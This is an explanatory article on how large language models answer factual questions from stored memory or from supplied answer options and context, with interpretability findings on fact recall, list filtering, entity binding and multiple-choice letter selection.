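# Memorised facts and supplied answer options: when language models answer from memory and when they keep to the choices given

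## What does it mean to answer from memory when options are supplied?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Its training text contains an enormous number of facts, so the model can answer many questions from memory, given only the question. Researchers call this memory parametric knowledge, after the network's parameters, the numbers set by training. People often add a document or a list of permitted answers to the question. This added text is called context, and it may agree with the model's memory, contradict it, or be irrelevant to the question.

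The singer Céline Dion, for example, is a Canadian, born in Charlemagne, Quebec, who won the Eurovision Song Contest for Switzerland in 1988. A model trained on text about her has probably stored links between her name and at least two countries, though her nationality is only Canadian.

### From a prompt to an answer

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In practice, the model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network first computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. In the textbook's simplified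 example, the vocabulary has four words and the text so far is "so long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax turns these into 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Choosing a token from these probabilities is called decoding. Software either takes the likeliest token or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the network again.

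A language model answers a question the same way it continues any other text. Its training text contains many questions followed by their answers, so an answer is a likely continuation of a question. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and then a high probability to "Darwin" as the next word. Developers strengthen this tendency with further training on questions and instructions. Everything in the prompt affects these probabilities, including a list of countries supplied as answer options.

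Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use the standard division of a factual query into subject, relation and object. If the subject is Céline Dion and the relation is nationality, the object is Canada. The query gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to produce the object. The relation has to be precise, because similar relations can have different objects. If the relation is "country represented at Eurovision", for example, the object is Switzerland. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested three commercial models on 995 public figures. The models' answers agreed with Wikidata, a public database of facts, at least 97% of the time on age but only 87 or 88% of the time on country of residence. Wang and Song attribute the gap to people whose citizenship, birthplace and home are in different countries.

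A direct query names the subject and asks for the fact outright, as in "What is Céline Dion's nationality?" Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, contrast this with a contextually mediated query, which introduces the subject through a short scene. In one of their examples, Alex arrives in Germany and heads for the political capital, and the question is which city Alex goes to. Answering takes the same fact as naming Germany's capital when asked directly, but the model has to work out what the question is about before it can use that fact.

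### What can limit the answer

The candidate set is the set of allowed answers. It can be given in the prompt, implied by the wording of the question, or applied to the output without the model having any information about it.

A supplied list is a set of candidate answers written into the prompt, such as "Choose one: Canada, Switzerland, France, Belgium." The list changes the model's scores, usually in favour of the listed items. Jurafsky and Martin show a template that offers "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative" and ends on an open bracket, which "strongly suggests" that one of the two letters comes next. Every other token still keeps some probability, so the model can answer from outside the list. *Zero-MELO* (2026), a project on recognising small gestures in video, gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash a set of labels and told them to use its exact strings. Depending on the model and the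 set of videos, it reports at least one label from outside the set for between 0.8% and 7.9% of clips. The count includes any departure from the exact wording, so some of these labels may be rephrasings of a listed one, and both models are now old.

A decoding restriction is a candidate set that software enforces. The software can block every token that would lead outside the set, or it can let the model write freely and ignore anything outside the set. Inoshita (2026) uses the second method in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*. The prompts for guessing nationality from a name list 99 permitted nationalities, and a program discards any entry whose nationality does not match one of them. *System1-Arena* (2026), a test of quick decisions, describes a stricter method. The prompt lists options under the letters A to D, and the software reads only the probabilities of those four letters at the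 point where the answer starts.

Scoring can restrict a model's answer to a set of options even when the prompt lists none. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. One of their two scoring methods picks whichever city has the higher probability under the model, the true capital or the false one. The prompt doesn't limit the answer to those two cities, so the one picked may be an answer the model would hardly ever write freely. The other method lets the model write up to ten tokens freely and searches the output for either city. The two methods mostly agreed in this experiment, but they may not in others.

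A question can also narrow the possible answers by implying their type. "Which continent?" has a handful of possible answers and "which city?" has thousands, but the model has to supply these candidates itself. Liu and colleagues tested nine kinds of fact in five languages and found that putting a question into a scene generally lowered accuracy, while accuracy on questions about continents stayed largely stable. They suspect that the small number of possible answers is the reason, but they did not vary that number while holding the rest of the question fixed.

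### The singer in four situations

All four prompts in the table ask for Céline Dion's nationality. The memory answer, which the model gives when asked the question alone, is "Canada" in each case.

| Text before the question | Options in the prompt | What answering from memory looks like |
|---|---|---|
| None | Canada, Switzerland, France, Belgium | The model picks Canada |
| None | Switzerland, France, Belgium | The model writes "Canada" anyway |
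| "Céline Dion is a plumber and a citizen of Belgium." | Canada, Switzerland, France, Belgium | The model picks Canada |
| "Céline Dion missed her bus this morning and walked to work." | Canada, Switzerland, France, Belgium, cannot determine | The model picks Canada |

When the list includes Canada and the model is given no text, picking Canada is correct by any standard. But this choice reveals little about how the model reached it, because a model with a firm memory would pick Canada, and so would one with a vague memory that the list helped to narrow down.

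When Canada is missing from the list, the answer "Canada" is true but breaks the instruction to choose a listed option. Whether that is an error depends on how the answer will be used. It is the better answer for someone who wants to know about the singer, but a program that accepts only the three listed strings cannot use it. All three listed options are false. The most tempting one, "Switzerland", may also come from memory, since Eurovision links the singer to that country, so a model can keep to the list and still draw on what it learned in training.

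The Belgian plumber example is a knowledge conflict, in which the memory answer is Canada and the context answer, the one the text supports, is Belgium. Canada is wrong if the task is to record what the text says about this person, since a plumber can share a famous singer's name, but right if the task is to answer a question about the singer and the sentence is a distraction. For their experiments in *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) turned the same facts into tasks where only the passage counts, tasks where only the model's memory counts, and tasks where the model should report both views. They note that earlier studies had mostly assumed that the model should follow the passage. A rate of "errors from memory" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these tasks the model was given.

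The sentence about the missed bus is a silent text, one that gives no evidence on the attribute in question. It has no context answer, so the list needs an abstention option such as "cannot determine". Without one, every choice would go beyond the text. Wang and Song instruct the model to use only what the text states or clearly implies, and otherwise to choose "cannot_determine". Under that rule, Canada is wrong even though it is true of the singer. They call this a memory shortcut, a label taken from memory when the task allows only what the text supports. One of their texts mentions only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, but GPT-5.6 Luna gave the American singer's occupation as entertainment.

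This kind of error is hard to catch. Wang and Song distinguish whether the text supports a label from whether the label is true of the named person. The text about the plumber supports "Belgium", although that label is false of the singer. The text about the woman who missed her bus doesn't support "Canada", but the label is true of the singer, so anyone who checks it against an encyclopedia will accept it.

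### Three acts under one name

People describe several of these outcomes by saying that the model ignored the options, or that memory overrode them. The phrase covers three different acts:

- an off-list answer, where the model names something that is not on the list ("Canada" when the options are Switzerland, France and Belgium);
- a contradicted choice, where it picks a listed item that the text contradicts (Canada for the Belgian plumber);
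- an unsupported choice, where it picks a listed item for which the text gives no evidence (Canada for the woman who missed her bus).

Only the off-list answer breaks the instruction to choose from the options. A model that picks Canada for the plumber follows that instruction but disregards the sentence about Belgium. In the missed bus example, there is no contrary evidence, and the model's error is failing to abstain by choosing "cannot determine".

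The three acts therefore need different remedies. Restricting decoding to the listed options prevents off-list answers, but it can't prevent a contradicted or unsupported choice of Canada, because Canada is one of the options. The rates of these acts can also differ. In Wang and Song's main test, no model made a contradicted choice that matched its memory, but one of the three models made many unsupported choices. A single figure for "ignoring the options" would have hidden this difference. The common claim that memory overrides the options combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

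### Telling where an answer came from

Suppose the model wrongly answers "France" to the question about the singer. It may have stored a wrong fact, relied on her French-sounding name, guessed, or favoured whichever option came first. The answer would be the same in each case, so we can't tell from the answer alone which of these happened.

A correct answer does not necessarily show that a model has memorised the fact. Saynova and colleagues give the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model completes with "Sweden". The model may have stored the author's birthplace, or it may be using the rule of thumb that people with Swedish-sounding names come from Sweden. They examined a widely used set of 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, completes correctly. They judged that 510 of the completions probably rested on such rules of thumb, and that 365 concerned subjects so obscure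 that the model was unlikely to have memorised them. These proportions should not be applied to current models, which have stored far more facts, but a correct answer from a current model could still come from either memory or a rule of thumb.

A model may also go along with the text because it has no memory of the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital, and did the same for other kinds of fact. After a false statement about who wrote a book, the smaller models almost never gave the real author, which looks like faithfulness to the context. But when the researchers asked for the author without the false statement, GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, got none right, so they had no memory for the text to override. For capitals, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters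 recalled 85% or more, so the false statements did conflict with what those models had memorised.

This is why studies first ask the question on its own. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's parametric knowledge on a query as its response to that query alone. The researchers then write a context that contradicts this response, ask again with the context included, and sort the new reply by whether it matches the memory answer, the context or neither. These labels show where an answer came from, not whether it is correct. If a model answered "France" when given only the question about the singer, "France" would count as its memory answer whether or not it was correct. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026), a study of conflicts across languages, also begins with a task that supplies the question and no context.

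Wang and Song ask the model whether it recognises a real person by name, and tell it not to guess. They later put invented names into the same texts as the famous ones. If the model answers "Canada" for Céline Dion but not for an invented name in the identical sentence, the famous name must have prompted that answer. The bare question alone cannot show this, because a reply that matches the memory answer might be a lucky guess.

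A memory answer recorded under one wording of a question may be a poor guide to a model's behaviour under another. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, rewording the question without changing the false statement shifted how often one model gave the memorised answer by as much as 95 percentage points. Sun and colleagues count an answer as the model's belief only if the model gives it under every rewording and also rejects the alternative. They distrust plain yes-or-no checks because models tend to agree with whatever the user asserts. Their strict filter excludes weakly held facts, which may well be the ones that a text or a list displaces most easily. They partly acknowledge this when they call the result a conservative lower bound.

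## How does a model retrieve a fact such as a person's nationality?

A model that has memorised Céline Dion's nationality completes the prompt "Céline Dion is a citizen of" with "Canada". The computation happens mostly at two tokens. The model gathers facts about the singer at the last token of her name, and it predicts the next word at the last token of the prompt, "of".

At every position the network keeps a vector, a long row of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text. Feed-forward sublayers, or MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), work on one position at a time and can act as a lookup table. Each layer computes

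new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

and passes the result to the next layer. Information flows only forwards through the text, so the vector at "Dion" contains nothing about the words that come after it.

### From the name to the country

Models usually process a name in pieces, called tokens, and must combine them to identify a person such as Céline Dion, because many people share her first name or surname. *Fact Finding* (2023), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studied this step in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using 1,500 athletes whose sport the model could name. The team found that attention heads in the first two layers gather the tokens of a name at its last token. The feed-forward sublayers of the next five layers then turn the gathered tokens into a vector that describes the athlete. Applying a simple linear formula to this vector gave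 the correct sport about 90% of the time.

The model does this lookup even without a question. When the team gave it only an athlete's name, with no mention of sport, the formula still worked on the resulting vector, though slightly less well.

The vector at the name comes to hold many attributes. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) passed this vector from intermediate layers directly through the model's output layer to see which words ranked highest. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top words in GPT-2 XL included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward sublayers cut that share by about 88%, while switching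 off attention sublayers cut it by less than 30%. The paper calls this build-up of attributes subject enrichment. For Céline Dion, one would expect "Canada", "Quebec" and "singer" to rise, and perhaps "Switzerland", which she represented at Eurovision.

One of these attributes must then reach the last position of the prompt. To find out how, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the words that express the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in the earlier layers. Blocking attention to the name lowered it by up to 60%, mostly in the middle and upper layers. So the last position first receives information about the relation, and then the attribute from the name.

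In 68% of the queries to GPT-2 XL, the attention output of at least one layer had the final answer as its top word. Attention had selected that word, because in the name's own vector it ranked only about 1,000th on average, out of some 50,000 tokens. Even for a famous Canadian, "Canada" may therefore rank low until an attention head selects it. The output layer then turns the vector at the last position into the logits that decide the next word.

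### How the account developed

The focus on the last token of the name goes back to Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who describe their method of causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" through GPT-2 XL, which normally continues with "Seattle". They ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of the name, which made "Seattle" less likely. In further runs they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its original value, and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

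Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, in layer 15 at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the feed-forward output at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention output. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward sublayers in the middle of the network store facts about the subject. They supported this by editing the weights of one such sublayer, for example to link the Space Needle with Paris.

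The editing is weaker evidence of where facts are stored than it seems, because other researchers later changed facts by editing layers where tracing had not located them, as Geva and colleagues point out. They also found facts stored more widely, across the early feed-forward sublayers and in attention heads. In 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, the weights of some head already linked the name to the attribute.

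*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the tracing on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and found a similar pattern. It also found that attention in the earliest layers has a strong effect at the end of the name, probably because it joins the name's tokens together. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early feed-forward sublayers play the key role in GPT-style models, but recall depends more on attention in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. Both may well follow the same broad sequence, but it isn't safe to say that feed-forward sublayers hold the facts in every model.

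All these experiments need access to a network's internal states, so they use small open models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied larger commercial models using only their answers. They tested the models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. They count it as recalled if the model can also answer four questions about it, two of which give the object and ask for the subject.

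GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% of them when they had to answer without thinking, that is, without writing out intermediate reasoning first. Failing any one of four questions counted as a failure to recall the fact. Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall directly. Encoding rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25. A model may have the nationality of a little-known singer from Quebec in its weights and still fail to give it when asked, a problem that hardly arises for a star like Céline Dion.

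### Adding up the name and the question

In Geva and colleagues' account, the last position acts as a query that extracts the nationality from the vector at the name. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found a cruder process, in which several signals each raise the logits of some words and the word with the highest total becomes the answer. They worked mainly with Pythia 2.8B and 106 prompts covering ten kinds of fact, including "is from the country of". Since the residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, and the step from it to the logits is nearly linear, they could calculate how much each component directly adds to each word's logit.

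Chughtai and colleagues identify some attention heads as subject heads, which read almost only the name and raise the logits of its attributes whatever the question is. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them raises the logit of "basketball". Relation heads read almost only the words of the relation and raise the logits of countries in general, in much the same proportions whoever the person is. Mixed heads do both, and the feed-forward sublayers at the last position also raise the logits of countries in general. Excluding components that lower the right answer's logit, subject heads supplied 18% of that logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward sublayers 30%. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the types of head are somewhat arbitrary, but removing the direct contribution of any type made the predictions worse.

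The table shows the idea with invented logits for "Céline Dion is a citizen of", simplified to two signals and four possible words.

| Word | Added by the name | Added by "is a citizen of" | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singer | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| Canada | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 0.65 |
| Switzerland | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.15 |
| France | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.15 |

The name alone would produce "singer", and the relation alone would produce "France", which scores slightly higher in this example because training text mentions it often. The model answers "Canada" because it is the only option that scores well on both signals, although neither ranks it first.

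If the prompt is instead "Céline Dion sang at Eurovision for", the vector at the name stays the same, because the new words come after it. If the name also still adds 1.0 to Switzerland and 2.5 to Canada, and the new words add 4.0 to Switzerland and 3.0 to Canada, the totals are 5.0 for Switzerland and 5.5 for Canada, so the model wrongly answers Canada. The name adds 1.5 more to Canada than to Switzerland, so the rest of the prompt has to add over 1.5 more to Switzerland than to Canada for the model to answer correctly. A list of options placed after the name has to overcome the same difference, though a model also has ways of reading a list that this sum leaves out.

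A real model may still answer the Eurovision question correctly, because a mixed head, or a stored link between Dion and Eurovision, could add what is missing. The simple sum may also be less accurate for nationality than for other kinds of fact. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of interpretable cases in which a head's attention to the name varied with the question, but all of them concerned countries. One head attended more to the name when the expected answer was a country or a city, which is closer to the query that Geva and colleagues describe. There were also early signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The additive account is a plausible starting point for today's far larger models, but it still needs testing on them.

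Adding up signals from many attention heads helps to explain how a model can answer reliably when single heads are unreliable, because errors in different directions matter less in the total. Chughtai and colleagues examined which words single heads made more likely for a given name. For Michael Jordan, one country head favoured "USA" and "America", while another favoured "Jordan" and "Nile", apparently responding to the surname as the name of the country. For Niels Bohr, who was Danish, one head ranked "Swedish" above "Danish".

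### Neurons tied to one entity

If the network joins a name's tokens into one entity so early, a particular place in the network may mark that entity. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that mark an entity. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one person. A neuron in a language model is one unit of a feed-forward sublayer. It detects a pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector back, scaled by how active the neuron is.

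They took 200 popular entities and put each into short prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name they recorded the activity of every neuron, and expressed it relative to that neuron's usual activity on 399 generic prompts. Each neuron then received the score

score = (mean activity)² ÷ standard deviation

taken over the prompts about one entity. A high score means that the neuron responds strongly and evenly, whatever the prompt says about the entity. The top neuron became the candidate for that entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the candidates were in the first six.

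A neuron that responds to a name might still play no part in recall, so the researchers tested this by changing the neurons' activity. When they multiplied the activity of the Barack Obama neuron by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidate neurons, 131 had a similarly selective effect. The researchers also tested whether switching on a neuron could take the place of a name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of an entity, and switched on one entity's neuron. With the Obama neuron on, "Who is the spouse of X?" became a question about Obama. Across 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name, the right answer was among the five most likely next tokens in 63% of cases, compared with 2% when they switched on another entity's neuron.

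The figure is striking but somewhat generous, because the researchers picked the best of nine strengths for each entity and the figure comes from the most favourable model. Counted by entity, switching on the neuron worked for 75 of 131 in Qwen2.5-7B and 23 of 37 in OLMo-7B, but only 5 of 40 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The entities were all well known, so the result is weak evidence about obscure people.

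It is also unclear whether the neurons detect entities or words. The top-ranked neuron stayed the same for most misspellings of Obama's name, for "FBI" and its full form, and for "Paris" in several scripts, which suggests that they detect entities. But the published list gives Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid the same neuron, and likewise Troy and Helen of Troy. Each pair ends in the same word, so some of these neurons may respond to a word more than to an entity. Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons, though, so names with the same last word don't always share one.

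The finding that Qwen models rely more on attention seems to conflict with the clear effects of feed-forward neurons in a Qwen model. Perhaps the two results concern different steps, with an early neuron identifying the person and attention supplying the facts. Suppressing the neuron and attention in the same model, separately and together, could test this.

### Knowing the person or guessing from the name

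When a model correctly gives a person's nationality as "Canada", the answer may come from memory, from the sound of the name or from the wording of the question. Saynova and colleagues built sets of prompts that separate these cases for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They asked for each fact in several wordings, such as "is a citizen of" and "holds a citizenship of". They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's three most likely answers for at least five wordings, and as guesswork if it was among them for only one.

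A model can answer confidently by using a rule of thumb, without recalling the fact. To check for reliance on the name, the researchers have the model complete the sentence "[name] is a common name in the following country:" and see whether it gives the same country. To check for reliance on the wording, they replace the name with "he" or "she". They also use invented people, about whom the model can't have memorised anything. An answer counts as exact recall only if it is confident and correct, concerns a fairly well-known subject, and shows no sign in these checks of relying on a rule of thumb.

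GPT-2 XL predicted that the invented Hirashima Hideyoshi was a citizen of Japan, a reasonable guess from the name. It also predicted that the invented Balo Windhair was a citizen of Canada, and the check with "he" and "she" indicated that this answer came from the prompt's wording. An old model could therefore correctly identify Céline Dion as Canadian without using her name.

The cases differ inside the network. For exact recall, causal tracing again pointed to the middle feed-forward sublayers at the last token of the name, and blocking attention to the name cut the answer's probability by about 80%. The earlier studies found the same pattern, but less sharply. Blocking attention to the name cut the probability by about 40% for guesswork and by almost nothing for rules of thumb. For rules of thumb, no single position stood out, and the answer seemed to come from feed-forward sublayers at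 the end of the prompt.

That last result is puzzling for guesses based on a name, because the model needs information about the name to make them. Part of the explanation is that the average also includes answers based on wording. For name-based guesses alone, blocking the name did lower the probability slightly. The researchers also blocked only nine layers at a time, so information about the name may have travelled through the other layers.

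When Saynova and colleagues mixed the three kinds of answer in roughly equal parts, the averaged tracing results looked much like recall, although only about a third of the answers were recall. This is a good reason to be cautious about older studies that selected facts only because the model got them right. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their own sorting of answers is imperfect too. One of their examples of exact recall is "Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore", but Ong is a common surname there, so the model may have guessed from the name.

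A model can also mix recall with guessing when it recalls the wrong person. GPT-2 XL linked the invented Adolphe Trudeau with Quebec, presumably because of the Canadian prime ministers named Trudeau. Inoshita deliberately uses such associations to predict nationality from a name. He prompts a model for up to four real people with the same or a similar name who are known from fields such as politics or science, and uses another prompt for people from sport and entertainment. The model gives a nationality for each person, and the most frequent nationality becomes the prediction. If the model recalls nobody, it is prompted for the nationality directly.

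The system reached an accuracy of 0.817 over 99 countries, well above that of prompts that have a model reason from the name itself. Inoshita's explanation is that models recall particular people more reliably than they apply rules about names. For example, the ending "-ovich" fits Russians, Ukrainians and Serbs, but a model that recalls a specific Ivan Petrovich can also recall his nationality. This is evidence of what a model can do when told to list namesakes, and a model asked only for the nationality may use a different internal process.

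The accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the system remembered an answer or guessed it. Given the name "Céline Dion", the system would probably recall the singer and correctly answer "Canada". It might also recall her when asked about a hypothetical Marc Dion from Lyon, and wrongly guess "Canada" for him.

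## How does a model choose an item from a list in the prompt?

A model can also use its attention heads to copy an answer from the prompt. If the prompt contains the list "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and a request for the fruit, the model only has to find "Peach" and repeat it.

At each position, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream. The query represents what the head is searching for, the key represents what the position has to offer, and the value is the information that the head can copy from there. At the end of the prompt, the head compares its query with the key of every position:

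score of a position = (query · key) ÷ √d

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and d is the length of the vectors. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. Suppose that "Peach" scores 4, the other four items score 0, and we ignore the rest of the prompt. Then "Peach" gets a weight of 0.93 and each of the others gets less than 0.02, so the head copies almost only "Peach".

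### A condition in the query

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that work this way in the middle layers of Llama-70B, an open model from Meta. When the prompt asks for a fruit, these heads attend from the last token to the fruit in the list. The name "filter heads" comes from programming, where a filter function keeps the list items that meet a condition.

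The researchers used activation patching, which replaces an internal state in one run of the model with the state from another run. They took the heads' query vectors from a prompt that asked for a fruit and put them into a prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle. In 86% of cases, the model's top choice became the fruit in the new list. This required patching 79 heads together, fewer than 2% of the model's total. Patching a single head often had too weak an effect, partly because other heads counteracted the change.

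The query holds the condition itself, such as "fruit", rather than the old prompt's answer, such as "Plum", which could have matched the new fruit by resemblance. The researchers tested this by taking queries from prompts that asked for a fruit but listed none, and the transfer still worked in 80% of cases. Adding the "fruit" and "vehicle" queries together made the model pick the one item that was either a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases. The heads also worked across several languages and list formats, but they failed almost completely at finding words that rhyme, a task that depends on sound more than meaning.

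The key is the other half of the comparison. When the researchers also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases. They then stopped the filter heads from passing anything from the list to the end of the prompt. Accuracy fell to 22.5% on questions that the model had answered perfectly, but was still 99.6% when they did the same to random heads. Accuracy at counting the items of a given kind fell only to 89.8%, so models must have other ways of handling some list tasks.

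### When the question comes before the list

In these experiments the question came after the list. When the question came first, patching the queries had almost no effect, although the model answered about 99% of questions correctly in either order. If "find the fruit" comes first, the model can check each item as it processes the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model stores the result as a match flag in the item's vector, so the last position only has to find the flag.

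They tested this by replacing each item's internal states with states for the same word in unrelated text, which removes any flag. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first, but stayed at 96% when it came last. They also added the flag to an item that did not fit the question, using states from a run in which that item was the right answer. When the question came first, the model generally chose that item.

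The model can use both methods at once. Queries from question-first prompts still carried the condition into question-last prompts in 40% of cases, so the filter heads were partly active even when the model relied mainly on flags. Exam-style multiple choice usually puts the question first, so flags probably matter more there than in the fruit example.

### Keeping two people and two countries apart

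A prompt often links items to each other, and the model has to track which belongs with which. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short texts about two people. In one example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model is asked which city Bob lives in. To answer, it has to pick Thailand rather than France from the prompt, then recall from memory that Thailand's capital is Bangkok.

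Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model marks each pair with a binding ID, an internal label that the name and the country share. The label is a vector that the model adds to the vector for the word:

- vector at "Alice" = Alice + name label 0
- vector at "France" = France + country label 0
- vector at "Bob" = Bob + name label 1
- vector at "Thailand" = Thailand + country label 1

When the question is about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label has the same number as his.

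To test this, they estimated the difference between country labels 1 and 0 by averaging over 500 samples. They added it at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand", which swaps the two labels but leaves the countries unchanged. LLaMA 30B then linked Bob with Paris and Alice with Bangkok, and accuracy measured against the original text fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the name labels had the same effect. Swapping both kinds of label brought accuracy back to at least 97%, because the pairs matched again. Adding random vectors of the same size made almost no difference. Moving the countries to each other's apparent positions in the text also changed little, so the model was relying on the labels rather than on which words were close together.

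These labels in effect number the pairs in order of mention, which works well for two or three pairs but not for long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on texts like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", with up to 20 such groups. They patched the state at the end of the prompt so that each lookup method would give a different answer. The group's number determined the answer near the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the signal spread to neighbouring groups.

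The models made up for this in two ways. They used the word in the question to find its partner (a lexical mechanism), and they followed a pointer directly to the answer word (a reflexive mechanism). For Gemma 2 2B, a formula that adds all three signals predicted the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for the group's number alone. If the two sharper signals fail, a model reading a long list of people and their nationalities may well give someone a neighbour's nationality.

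A model also needs binding to answer from the context. In the example of the Belgian plumber, the model has to link "citizen of Belgium" to the name in that sentence before it can answer from the text rather than from its memory of the singer.

### From an option to its letter

Lettered options add another step. To choose Canada from "(A) Canada, (B) Switzerland, (C) France, (D) Belgium", the model must answer "A", a letter that has nothing to do with Canada outside this prompt.

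Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, argue that models first settle on an option and then find its letter. They trained probes, which are simple linear formulas that read a property from an internal vector, to identify the winning option in school science questions with four options. The probes used the state of Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen3 8B at various positions in the prompt. Just after the last option, before the model had reached the word "Answer", the probes were already accurate in the middle layers. At the end of the prompt, they were accurate only in later layers.

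The probes were trained on options with their usual letters, so they could have been relying on either the winner's place in the list or its letter. Wong and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters without retraining the probes. If Canada comes first but has the letter C, its place and letter point to different answers. Just after the last option, the probes still identified the winner's place but not its letter. Near the answer, they identified the letter but not the place, and their accuracy for the letter was close to perfect in the late layers.

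This is good evidence about when each piece of information becomes readable, but weaker evidence about what the model uses. Patching the part of the state that the probe reads had a negligible effect on the answer when applied just after the last option, and a strong effect only when applied at the final open bracket.

A different test did find a cause among the options, in a signal at the line break after each one that indicates whether that option is correct. Wong and colleagues swapped this signal between the right option and a wrong one. In Llama, the swap moved the logit for the wrong option's letter 75 to 87% of the way to its level in a prompt where that letter was correct. In Qwen, it moved the logit 38 to 45% of the way. The signal looks much like a match flag, and the question did come before the options in these prompts. The models may therefore rely more on the separate signals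 after each option than on a single record of the chosen option. The test covered only two fairly small models, so the details could differ in others.

The model's internal state at the end of an option can also encode the option's letter. Feng and Steinhardt found this in a task where the model classified a film review using options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", listed before the review. They replaced the states at the end of each option with those from a prompt in which the letters were swapped. This almost completely reversed the answers, even though the copied states came from identical text. In this task, the model had linked the letter directly to the option, without a shared binding ID. The result comes from one 13-billion-parameter model, but it suggests how an attention head could obtain the right letter by attending to the end of the right option.

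Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, found heads that attend in this way and named them select-and-copy heads. The researchers scored each option by multiplying a head's query at the end of the prompt by its key at the line break after the option, without the model's adjustment for position. They took the highest-scoring option as the head's choice. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most reliable of these heads were in layers 12 to 21 of 32, and switching off the whole set reduced accuracy to near chance.

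A single head's choice was often better than the model's answer. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of questions correctly, while its best head chose correctly on 64%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 59% and the head 62.5%, and in Llama 3 70B the head did slightly worse than the model. The researchers needed some questions with known answers to find the best head, so the model could not have just used it. Even so, a model that gives the wrong letter may still have identified the right option.

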